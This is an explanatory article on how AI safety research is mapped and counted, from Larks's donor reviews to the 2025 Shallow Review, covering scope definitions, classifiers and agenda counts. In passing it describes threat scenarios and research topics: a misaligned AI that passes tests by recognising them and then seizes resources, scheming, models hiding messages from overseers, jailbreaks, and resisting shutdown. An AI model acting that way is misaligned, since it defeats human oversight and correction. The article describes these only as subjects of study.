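# Literature mappings and annual reviews of technical AI safety research

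## What is a literature mapping of AI safety research, and what does it count?

A literature mapping of AI safety research is a systematic attempt to list, sort or count research on making artificial intelligence safe. Some mappings are long annotated lists that a few people write once a year. Others come from software that scans the titles and abstracts of tens of thousands of papers and counts those that seem to be about safety. Newcomers use them to find out who works on what, and people who set research priorities use them to look for gaps.

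Published counts of AI safety papers vary widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that about 45,000 safety-related articles were published from 2018 to 2023. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Much of that gap comes from choices both teams made before they began classifying papers.

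Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to keep AI systems from causing harm, as distinct from work on law and policy. For example, a researcher might train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs, or look inside a neural network for signs that it is producing a falsehood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, excludes policy research and covers work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

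### Threat models

A threat model describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which system or actor does what and why nobody stops it. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, splits the idea into a development model, which describes how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. Researchers need the development model because a safety technique has to work on the systems companies actually build, and they need the risk model to know what the technique has to prevent. Shah added that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either.

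In the most familiar scenario, a single misaligned system, meaning one whose behaviour or aims conflict with what its developers intend, seizes power. It behaves well in tests because it can tell that they are tests. Once in use, it acquires money and computing power too quickly for anyone to shut it down.

Misuse is different because the model does what its user asks. For example, someone who could not make a biological weapon alone might download a model, remove its safeguards and follow the model's instructions. Nobody can recall the model, since anyone may already have a copy.

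In a more recent scenario with no single culprit, firms and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems, each for sensible reasons, until people no longer control the institutions they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that existing incentives could cause this without any sudden leap in what AI can do and without hostile machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, contrasts them with conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

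Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, sort the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Of these four, gradual displacement is closest to a structural risk. Their technical proposals focus on misuse and misalignment, so they do much less to address gradual displacement.

### Topics within the field

Mappings usually sort papers by subdomain, a topic category within safety research, and rarely by threat model. A few of these subdomains need a definition.

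Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to explain what it computes. Alignment training changes a model's behaviour towards what its developers or users intend. Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a model to find its failures. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, for example by having two models argue opposite sides of a question. AI control is research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Researchers also test for scheming, in which a model appears to comply while covertly pursuing aims its overseers would reject. Multi-agent safety research studies risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

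The meaning of a term can vary between mappings. Casper and Mindermann use "control" for any monitoring of, or intervention in, a finished system, whether or not anyone suspects misalignment. Two mappings can therefore list rather different papers under "control".

### Four kinds of mapping

A narrative yearly review is a written guide to the past year's work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the group Arb Research, groups about 800 links under short descriptions of the aim of each line of work. Its writers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. But a narrative review can include blog posts, standing criticisms and unsuccessful work, which a table of counts tends to leave out.

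In a systematic literature review, researchers set the question, search method and inclusion rules in advance and publish them so that others can repeat the search. This method suits a narrow question better than a broad field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is close to a systematic review. It is a structured review that looks for unsolved problems in risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, in that order, and for the actors best placed to solve them. However, it covers only risk management, not all of technical safety research.

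In a bibliometric count, people define what counts as safety, a classifier applies that definition to a very large set of abstracts, and the matching papers are counted by year, topic or country. Silva and Oduro's study is one example. The main advantage is coverage, since no team could read 69,290 papers at two hours each. The drawback is that most of the papers are counted without anyone reading them.

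A database or tracker stays online, and its maintainers keep updating it. For example, an earlier release of ETO's Research Almanac ran to the end of 2023, and ETO's *AI safety* page now covers 2019 to 2024. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes another example, the AI Safety Research Tracker. On the Tracker's website, visitors can search all 2,328 papers that were classified as safety research and read the classifier's reasoning for each.

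These kinds overlap. The Tracker is also a bibliometric count, and Arb Research has considered turning its yearly review into a continuous one.

### Five choices behind every figure

A mapping's corpus is the set of documents it examines to find those about safety. Silva and Oduro used the main-track papers of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The Tracker used 55,794 papers from three machine-learning conferences, and warns that a large part of safety work appears elsewhere, in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Arb Research used preprints, forum posts and a year of Twitter posts. The choice of corpus can leave a topic almost absent from a mapping. The Tracker has 9 papers on AI control from eight years of conferences, while the 2025 Shallow Review lists 22 outputs on control from one year.

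A mapping next needs a scope definition, the rule that decides which documents in the corpus count as AI safety research. A paper on keeping a driverless car's vision accurate in fog counts under ETO's definition, which covers work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. It does not count for Casper and Mindermann, who consider only general-purpose AI. Silva and Oduro would classify it under reliability, because they reserve "safety" for highly capable systems and for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and mass-casualty weapons.

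Silva and Oduro say that their definition is a design choice, and they compared their labels with an earlier, broader classification by Roytburg and Miller. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% as safety. Both teams classified the same papers, so a difference in corpus cannot explain the result.

A mapping can count papers, research agendas or people. The Shallow Reviews count research agendas, which are lines of work spanning several papers or groups that share an aim or method. "Sparse coding", which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, counts as one agenda with 44 listed outputs. "Scientist AI", a plan for powerful systems that model the world without acting in it, also counts as one agenda, with 2 outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents (one is a person's full-time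 work for a year) work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' outputs by company training teams. Yet it lists only 18 outputs for iterative alignment during and after pretraining, so a ranking by people would place this work far higher than a ranking by papers.

A mapping also needs a category scheme, the list of subdomains into which the papers are sorted. The Tracker has 17, and it separates red-teaming (286 papers) from adversarial robustness (298), which concerns a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. If the two were merged, the new category would have 584 papers and would replace alignment training (457) as the second largest, after interpretability.

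Finally, the counting rule determines how to count a paper that fits several categories. Silva and Oduro's classifier gives each paper a primary label, the single subdomain under which it is counted in their table of topics, and may add a secondary label. The Shallow Review can list the same work in several places. If a paper uses interpretability to detect scheming, counting by primary label adds 1 to only one of the two topics, full counting adds 1 to both, and fractional counting adds a half to each.

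### Precision and recall

A classifier, either a person or a program, then has to apply the definition, and will wrongly flag some papers as safety research and miss others. Precision is the share of flagged papers that meet the definition. Recall is the share of all papers meeting the definition that the classifier flags.

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers and 50 of them are about safety. A classifier flags 60 papers, of which 40 are right.

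| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About safety | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not about safety | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier flags 60 papers, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. A third of the papers it flags are not about safety, even though it labels 970 of the 1,000 correctly. When relevant papers are rare, even a small error rate among the irrelevant ones, here 950 papers, produces many false positives relative to the number of relevant papers.

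Anyone who knows the precision and recall can correct the total by multiplying the number of flagged papers by precision and dividing by recall. Here that gives 60 × 0.67 ÷ 0.80, or about 50. This doesn't identify the 20 papers that were wrongly flagged or the 10 that were missed.

A looser classifier usually gains recall and loses precision. Silva and Oduro chose this trade-off for their first screen, which kept a paper whenever the model was unsure, because a later stage could remove a wrong inclusion but not recover a dropped paper. The screen kept 3,172 candidate safety papers, and a second reading with longer instructions confirmed 2,182 of them. They also had a second model relabel samples and reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, though two models can agree on a wrong label.

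ETO staff instead annotated articles by hand, then built simple labelling rules from keywords and other clues, and kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. Those rules supplied the training labels for the final classifier, so the 74% applies to the rules, not the final count. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

Both measures depend on the scope definition. A classifier that flags the fog paper is correct under ETO's definition but wrong under Silva and Oduro's.

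### Why topics do not reveal scenarios

Most subdomains are named after methods, and one method can help prevent several kinds of catastrophe. Interpretability, for example, might reveal hidden goals in a model, or it might help engineers find and remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A count of interpretability papers does not separate these two uses.

Casper and Mindermann's report makes the overlap easy to see because it arranges the same research twice, by type of work and by area of risk. Its section on the safety of openly downloadable models appears under cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and child safety. The report also lists several types of work under loss of control, including evaluations, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and checks on the AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

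Even a category named after a harm can mix threat models. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo points out that people usually discuss bioweapons as a danger from terrorists with open-source AI, although states have probably built most of the worst ones. Releasing models openly looks reckless if the worry is terrorists, but it might help defenders if the worry is states, which will have the AI anyway. So two papers under "biorisk" could rest on opposite assumptions about what would make the world safer.

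A mapping can start from the scenarios instead. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by a team at DeepMind, collects accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe and groups them by mechanism. It does not count the research aimed at preventing each scenario. Counting that research would require someone to judge which scenario each paper bears on. The Tracker's makers wanted to include a score for relevance to existential risk but left it out because language models judged relevance poorly and people sometimes disagreed with each other.

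Some mappings define their scope in ways that exclude whole scenarios. The Shallow Review largely sets aside misuse and indirect risks. ETO counts only side effects that follow directly from a deployed system, and its example of an excluded article is one on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government. Research on gradual disempowerment will often be excluded for the same reason, so a low count in ETO's data would be weak evidence that little of it exists.

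## How did people map the field between 2016 and 2024?

In December 2016 a pseudonymous writer called Larks posted a long guide for donors who wanted to reduce the risks of AI but did not know which organisation to choose. *2017 AI risk literature review* covers research from December 2015 to November 2016, despite the year in its title. Larks had seen evaluations of single organisations but no comparison between them, and likened the job of comparing them to that of a securities analyst. Larks wrote a new edition every year until 2021, the later ones under the title "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison".

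### Reviews for donors

Larks read what each organisation had published during the year and compared it with the organisation's spending. AI safety has no unit like the years of life gained that GiveWell can use to evaluate global health charities, because nobody can observe how much a theorem reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Larks therefore judged how much each paper added to work on a known problem and whether researchers with no concern for safety would have written it anyway.

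In this comparison, Larks saw different strengths in two research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which spent about $1.75 million in 2016, worked on the mathematics of how an AI system could reason about itself and other systems. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford spent about $1.4 million on a broader programme, including ways to interrupt an AI system while it was learning. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because someone might build general AI in a way that made MIRI's mathematics irrelevant, for instance by adding enough layers to a neural network. But Larks also thought that nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. Larks decided to donate to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and published the decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could form their own view first.

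Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, to keep organisations accountable. Larks acknowledged that this favours older groups, because they have a record to assess. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had opened only in August 2016 and had no record yet. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had existed for more than two years and still had no research on its website.

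The organisation-by-organisation format was also poorly suited to work from elsewhere. Larks thought that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical problems for mainstream machine-learning researchers, was arguably the best paper of 2016. It was written by researchers at Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, together with Paul Christiano, and not published by any of the organisations under review, so Larks had to discuss it in a short section on "other papers". By 2021 the difficulty had grown, and Larks remarked that the best work was increasingly happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not need donations.

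The last edition, which Larks posted on 23 December 2021, was also partly a topic map. Larks gave most papers one of 21 tags, chosen informally, so that readers could search for a subject across organisations. Some of the tags look odd today, such as "Other" for TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. Larks also asked each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The most common answer, by a wide margin, was the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supports individual safety researchers.

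Judging by output only works if people publish. By 2020 MIRI kept its new research private by default, and Larks saw no good answer for donors, because charlatans can take advantage of donors who fund secret work on trust, but donors who refuse to fund it give researchers a financial reason to publish results that might be dangerous.

Alex Flint, who had helped check the first review, raised a more basic doubt in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. Flint praised Larks for reading the papers instead of counting them, but pointed out that every conclusion then depends on knowing what valuable research looks like. Flint did not think anyone could recognize it quickly, and found it very hard even several years later to name the work from 2012 or 2018 that had advanced understanding. If Flint is right, a ranking made within weeks of the year's end is a weak guide to value,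 however carefully the reviewer reads.

On 30 August 2022, in *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks announced that there would be no review that year. The work took too long, and Larks now had many conflicts of interest. Larks also argued that small donors, the review's main audience, no longer had a purpose now that large funders such as Open Philanthropy and FTX were active. If a large funder already supported an organisation, a small gift would mostly save the funder money. If large funders had rejected the organisation, the small donor was probably wrong to like it. If they had never heard of it, Larks probably could not help. One commenter replied that the review could now do more good by changing the minds of the large funders. Another suggested a research assistant, which Larks had already advertised for in the 2021 edition, but the series ended with that edition.

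### Shah's newsletter and review

Researchers, unlike donors, needed to keep up with each other's work. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018 to tell them what was worth reading. Shah argued in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* that the main product was a large public spreadsheet of papers with summaries, categories and opinions, and that people should think of the emails as a by-product. Each issue listed that week's additions to the spreadsheet.

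By April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers, although Shah estimated that only 100 to 200 could be safety or policy researchers. Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, and two other writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, contributed a few hours more. Deciding whether to include a paper took about five minutes; reading and summarising took nearly all the time. Shah expected to keep adding every link to the spreadsheet but did not expect the summaries to keep pace with the field. The spreadsheet also did not systematically cover work before 2018, and often missed good theoretical work on the nature of agents because Shah found that work hard to understand.

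Shah considered the risk that if nearly everyone in a field reads the same summary, they may all come to believe the same thing and then treat each other's agreement as independent evidence. Shah thought this unlikely to do much harm, since existing researchers would not adopt a big idea merely because others held it. The newsletter's audience kept growing, and Shah reported 2,443 subscribers in the *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective*.

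Shah also wrote *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which covers 2019 and some work from 2018. It draws on about 500 articles and links to more than 300 of them. Larks had organised everything by institution, but Shah left out the names of authors and institutions so that readers could weigh an argument without relying on trust in whoever made it. The review moves between related ideas, for example from arguments about why AI might be dangerous to the worry that a trained system might pursue a goal different from the one it was trained on. Shah tried to describe each position in terms its authors would accept and put personal opinions in italics. The headings were less successful, which Shah attributed partly to AI safety work being hard to cluster.

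Shah's review barely covers interpretability or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), because Shah had not been following those subjects. It also gives little space to papers whose main result was a better score on some measure, since there is little to write about them in a yearly review beyond the score. Those choices suit a guide to ideas, but the review is a poor guide to how much research each topic attracted, because interpretability and adversarial robustness are among the largest topics in the AI Safety Research Tracker's later count.

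### A database with written rules

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on 22 December 2020. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Unlike Larks and Shah, Riedel and Deibel (2020) set out exact rules for what belonged in the field. They explained that they wanted to help donors compare organisations and to give later projects a bibliography to build on.

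Riedel and Deibel included only papers that were motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well and had substantive content about it. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because they knew that some authors avoid the subject in case colleagues might find it strange, and did not want to penalise them. But they excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. Papers also had to be addressed to researchers and meet a low threshold of seriousness, but did not need peer review. Riedel and Deibel divided the papers into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta" safety, which includes forecasting and governance.

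Riedel and Deibel asked 17 organisations for lists of their research and searched existing reviews for more. The core of their database was about 360 papers, reports and books that those organisations had produced since 2016, and they aimed for nearly complete coverage of these. The database also included about 570 items from earlier years, other institutions or blogs, but its coverage of these was much less complete. When several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally among them, applying fractional counting to institutions.

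Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Across all organisations they fell only from 92 to 82, so papers from outside the 17 must have risen from 19 to 32. Adding blog posts turned the fall into a rise. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, a move towards blogging and delays in learning about new papers, but each explanation had a problem. Delays, for instance, should have reduced the count of governance and forecasting papers too, but that count had not fallen. The drop was also surprising because when a journal published an old preprint, they moved the paper to the year of publication, which tends to increase the count for the latest year. They warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of the data.

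In the comments, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed to a bias in the collection. The database included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others on helping image classifiers cope with distorted pictures. It left out another 2019 paper led by Hendrycks on the same general subject, which had four times as many citations and would have topped that year's list. Steinhardt argued that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. The database would tend to miss work by doctoral students with no such connection.

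Riedel accepted that the coverage was unfair to unaffiliated researchers but thought that both papers were borderline, since people would probably have written them without any worry about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that about half of DeepMind's papers in the database would fail the same test. Riedel agreed and was willing to drop most of them. Steinhardt also suspected that a rule about motivation encourages compilers to rely on an institution's reputation, because they cannot see why somebody wrote a paper. Riedel conceded this but saw no practical alternative, because two people could not assess the quality of every paper and far too many papers were merely relevant to safety. He asked for a better rule, but Steinhardt did not offer one in that discussion.

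Steinhardt's objection matters to anyone using the counts because applying a rule based on motivation requires knowledge of the authors. Two careful people could apply such a rule to the same paper and disagree, even if both had read it correctly. A stranger or a computer can apply a rule based on content, such as ETO's, to an abstract.

### Counting and clustering by machine

Other researchers meanwhile used statistics to describe the field. In a 2020 bibliometric study, Juric and colleagues found that publication had grown markedly since 2015. They named value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that match human values, as the most important long-term topic. That choice is better read as their judgement, because publication counts can show growth but not which topic matters most.

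In CSET's report *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya looked for groups of researchers within three preselected topics: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness concerns how reliably a system works. In reward learning, developers don't specify the system's objective directly, so the system has to learn what its objective should be as well as how to achieve it. Toner and Acharya used the Map of Science, a CSET tool that groups scientific papers by their citations. Papers that mostly cite one another form a cluster, even if they use different terms.

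Toner and Acharya found eight such clusters in the three chosen topics, which CSET noted do not cover all of AI safety. Citations show which researchers build on each other's work, so two communities that study the same problem without reading each other will appear as separate clusters.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, grouped articles by their text instead. They collected alignment research because it was spread across so many outlets that newcomers struggled to get into the field. Their analysis used the two largest sources, the preprint server arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post and discuss their work. Output was very uneven, with six researchers having more than 60 articles each across the two.

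To group articles by their text, researchers first use a language model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Articles with similar content get similar lists, so if the numbers are used as coordinates, those articles lie close together. Suppose each list had only two numbers. One article on learning human preferences might be at (0.9, 0.2), a second at (0.8, 0.3), and an article on the theory of rational decisions at (0.1, 0.9). The first two are 0.14 apart, while the first and third are 1.06 apart, so a computer can group the first two by distance alone.

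The next step is clustering, in which an algorithm looks for groups of nearby points. A common method, k-means, works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centre points among the articles.
2. The algorithm assigns every article to its nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of the articles assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no article changes cluster.

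The algorithm produces groups without names. A person has to read some of the articles in each group and decide what they have in common.

Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters. Clustering does not require a list of topics written in advance, so it avoids some of the arguments about categories that come with hand labelling. But the analyst still influences the number of clusters, either by choosing it directly, as in k-means, or through the settings of other algorithms. The result therefore does not show that the field has exactly five natural parts.

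Publications on the Alignment Forum rose quickly, but the number of arXiv papers seemed to have fallen in recent years. This surprised the team, who found that the fall was spurious. They corrected the problem in the dataset they released, as they explained in a shorter account, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

Riedel and Deibel had seen a similar fall in technical papers for 2020 and had never found the cause. Incomplete collection could be the cause there too, because the newest papers are the hardest to find, but a simple delay doesn't explain why the number of governance and forecasting papers did not fall. A sudden drop at the end of a series of paper counts is probably a reason to check how the papers were collected before looking for a change in the research.

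### From organisations to agendas

A new kind of yearly review appeared in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which listed research agendas and asked readers to correct any mistakes. It mentioned Larks's reviews and said that, unlike them, it was not mainly meant to direct donations. The 2023 and 2024 Shallow Reviews describe what each agenda is meant to achieve, estimate how many people work on it and point to its critics.

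The 2023 edition has four main headings: understanding existing models, controlling AI systems, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. "Control" is a broad category that includes preventing deception, editing models and teaching them human values. The editors warned that their categories overlap substantially and added cross-references between related entries.

An agenda is also a much less uniform unit than an organisation with a budget. Some entries in the 2023 review cover a very large laboratory, while others cover one person or a loose network of people doing similar things. The editors suggested using their estimates of staff and funding to judge the difference. The *Methodology* for the 2025 edition explains that work can be grouped into an agenda by shared leaders and collaborators as well as by a shared aim or method. The number of agendas under a heading is therefore a poor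 measure of how much work is going on there.

Listing work by agenda solved the problem that Larks had run into with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Work at a company, or by people at several universities, could now have an entry beside the work of charities, and readers could see everyone pursuing one idea in the same place. Listing critics also gave readers more than one reviewer's opinion. However, the Shallow Reviews dropped the comparison of results with spending. A donor can use one to find out what an agenda is for and roughly how many people work on it, but has to decide without the editors' help whether the money produced good research.

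## How is the 2025 Shallow Review made, and what does it contain?

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the third and by far the longest edition in a series that began in 2023. Arb Research produced it with funding from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, and sorts about 800 links into 74 research agendas.

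The 2025 Shallow Review describes itself as "substantially a list of lists". It is meant to help readers look up what is happening in the field or find something they half remember reading. It is also meant to show new researchers some of their options, along with the usual criticisms of each, and point them to people who know more. The review is available as a long forum post, a spreadsheet and a website, and its data and code are public. A commentary on the year, planned as a short introduction, grew to about 6,000 words and became a separate piece.

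Coefficient Giving also funds many of the agendas in the review. This matters less because the writers, unlike Larks, don't rank agendas or recommend donations, but they still chose which work to include and which criticisms to cite.

### What the review covers

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". This includes limiting how powerful AI systems become (capability restraint), getting them to follow instructions, giving them good values, controlling them, and making people aware of the risks. The 2025 Shallow Review leaves out most work on capability restraint.

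The 2025 Shallow Review also leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, intelligence-gathering from public sources, resilience, indirect risks, AI rights and general tests of what models can do. Finally, it leaves out work close to policy or commercial products, such as standards, legislation, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity.

Some of these exclusions follow from the word "unintended". A person who uses a model to design a weapon intends the harm, so most misuse falls outside the definition. But the definition does cover indirect risks. If people gradually lost control of their institutions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, that would be a large negative effect that nobody intended. The writers simply chose to leave most work on such risks out of the review.

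The writers did not apply the exclusions strictly. Three of the review's agendas deal largely with misuse: testing whether models know how to make biological and chemical weapons (6 outputs), making openly downloadable models harder to abuse (5), and building filters and monitors that block harmful requests (6). The review also includes Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, under an agenda called "Aligned to who?", which concerns the variety of human values. The writers probably included work on misuse and indirect risk where it overlapped with something they wanted to cover, so the 17 outputs on misuse are not a measure of how much misuse research exists.

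### From links to entries

The team collected links throughout the year and searched more widely when the project began. They took every preprint on arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum, all posts about AI on the related site LessWrong, several other people's reading lists, some conference pages and the results of a less systematic search of Twitter. A search for "alignment" also returned papers on indexing sequences, where the word means something else, and the team had to remove them.

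This method favours people the team already knew about. Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper on the internal workings of language models without using any of the three search terms. The paper is collected automatically if the student is on the list of 120, but otherwise somebody has to notice it. Steinhardt made a similar complaint about Riedel and Deibel's database.

Arb Research reports that the raw scrape had more than 2,000 links, of which about 700 made it into the review. Elsewhere the writers mention more than 3,000 links, and their released data has 3,300 candidates. These figures may describe different stages of the work. Depending on the figure used, the team kept roughly a fifth to a third of the links it found.

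At first the writers did everything by hand. After about 300 links, with the number growing fast, they built software to fetch pages and used language models to extract details such as authors, discard irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for each of the rest. They gave the models one simple task at a time and checked the results. The models still systematically missed things, so the writers set the filter to discard only clearly irrelevant links, then reviewed all the remaining links and reclassified them by hand. The checks were not perfect, since a reader later found invented titles in one entry.

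The writers also drew up the list of agendas by hand, starting from the 2024 list and revising it to fit the new papers and their own knowledge of the field. They tried having a language model build categories from the papers, as well as automated clustering like that used by Kirchner and colleagues in 2022, but found the results poor. They then divided about 70 agendas among themselves, and split or merged many of them as they worked.

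Each entry took about two hours, compared with about one hour when Stephen McAleese and the other writers made the 2024 edition. Two hours on each of 74 agendas comes to roughly 150 hours, not counting the time spent collecting links. The largest entry has 57 outputs, which leaves about two minutes for each. The writers can't have read most of those papers closely, and they don't claim to. They describe their method as "skimming papers, staring at long lists".

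Ten friends who work in AI safety then reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. After revising it, the writers asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Many of the people they thank have their own work in the review, so they are well placed to spot a missing paper but have less reason to suggest a missing criticism. The writers also searched for criticisms separately, for example by checking which later papers cite a work, but think their coverage is still "likely severely lacking".

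### One entry, field by field

The website has a page for each agenda, and most of these pages have the same fields. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) is a short example.

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study a version of that problem now by using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

**Theory of change.** This field explains how the research is supposed to make AI safer. Here it has three steps:

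1. Researchers find ways to supervise a more capable model that work better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.
2. They check whether these methods fail as models become more capable.
3. They use the methods to get more out of weak supervision, and measure where it breaks down.

The theory of change is a plan, and its presence does not mean that anyone has shown the plan to work.

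The **general approach** is "engineering", which means trying something, looking at what the model produces and trying again. The other options are "behavioural" (studying how a model's outputs depend on its inputs), "cognitive" (studying the algorithms inside it) and "maths/philosophy" (supplying concepts for the other approaches). The 2025 Shallow Review took this scheme from Richard Ngo.

The **target case** is the writers' guess about how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter most. Their notes describe three levels. In the optimistic case, models' written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers, and models can't easily deceive people. In the worst case, models commonly seek power and can hide messages in ordinary text. The pessimistic case lies between the two. The writers label weak-to-strong generalization "average case", which is probably another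 name for the optimistic level. If so, they do not expect this agenda to help much against a model that is already deceiving its supervisors.

The page's "Names" field lists Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek. The four outputs have 21 authors between them, including Engels and Baek but not Belrose, so the field is better read as a list of people to contact than as a list of everyone involved.

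**Estimated FTEs.** The estimate is 2 to 20 full-time equivalents, a range too wide to show much more than that the agenda is small.

The agenda's listed outputs are four papers. One of them, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, casts doubt on having AI systems supervise each other. The review also cites it as a criticism of another agenda, "Supervising AIs improving AIs". An output can therefore count towards an agenda's total while giving a reason to doubt that agenda.

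The forum post's version of the same entry also lists two critical papers and the funders, links to related agendas, and tags the entry with an alignment problem that the work might help solve.

Some agendas fit this format better than others. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is a coherent programme, but "iterative alignment" has no leader, and many of the people doing it may not think of it as an agenda.

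### Adding up the outputs

The website has a count beside each agenda on pages such as *Black-box safety*, *White-box safety* and *Evals* (2025). Black-box work studies or changes a model's behaviour without needing to look inside it, and white-box work examines its internals. The forum post has the same counts for these agendas and for the smaller headings. The totals below leave out the separate lists for individual companies.

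| Heading | Agendas | Listings | Share | Largest agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 29% | Control (22) |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 | 202 | 26% | Sparse coding (44) |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% | Various red-teaming (57) |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% | Three agendas with 10 each |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 8% | "Aligning what?" (13) |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 5 | 25 | 3% | Supervising AIs improving AIs (8) |
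| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% | Brain-like AGI safety (6) |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% | |

The first three headings have 607 of the 772 listings, or 79%. Safety by construction, where researchers look for ways to get assurances about what an AI system will do, has fewer listings than the 18 under unlearning, a single agenda where researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

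"Various red-teaming" is one of the three agendas with the most listings, at 57. Many of its papers are about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Others test whether a model will resist being shut down or act against the company using it.

The 2025 Shallow Review has 44 listings for sparse coding, but this count doesn't show how contested the method had become. The review cites criticisms of the method, including a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it was giving sparse coding lower priority after disappointing results.

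The capability evaluations agenda has 34 listings and covers tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The writers exclude general capability tests but include those they thought relevant to safety. The website calls all its listings "papers", but this agenda includes several opinion posts and a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy offering $40 million for safety research.

The company lists add 54 more works: 21 for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. That brings the total to 826, close to the writers' round figure of 800, but it counts many of the company works twice because they also appear under an agenda. The section on companies also includes each company's safety teams and funders, and brief, mostly unflattering notes on Chinese developers.

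### Repeats and borderline placements

The 772 listings include some works more than once, because the writers deliberately put a work under every agenda where they think a reader might look for it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper led by Miles Wang at OpenAI, appears under emergent misalignment, character training and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training), as well as in OpenAI's own list. This full counting helps readers who are browsing but is less convenient for finding out how many papers there are.

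Repeated listings are much more common under some headings than others. At least 10 of the 25 listings under using AI to solve alignment are for works also listed elsewhere among the agendas. Four of the six works listed under debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, also appear under black-box safety.

Other repeats look like mistakes. *Agentic Misalignment*, which tests whether models would act as insider threats, and Petri, a tool for auditing models, each appear twice in the "various red-teaming" agenda, so its 57 entries cover 55 different titles. Two titles also appear twice in capability evaluations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* counts twice towards multi-agent work, although it first appeared as a preprint in August 2024, before the review's period began.

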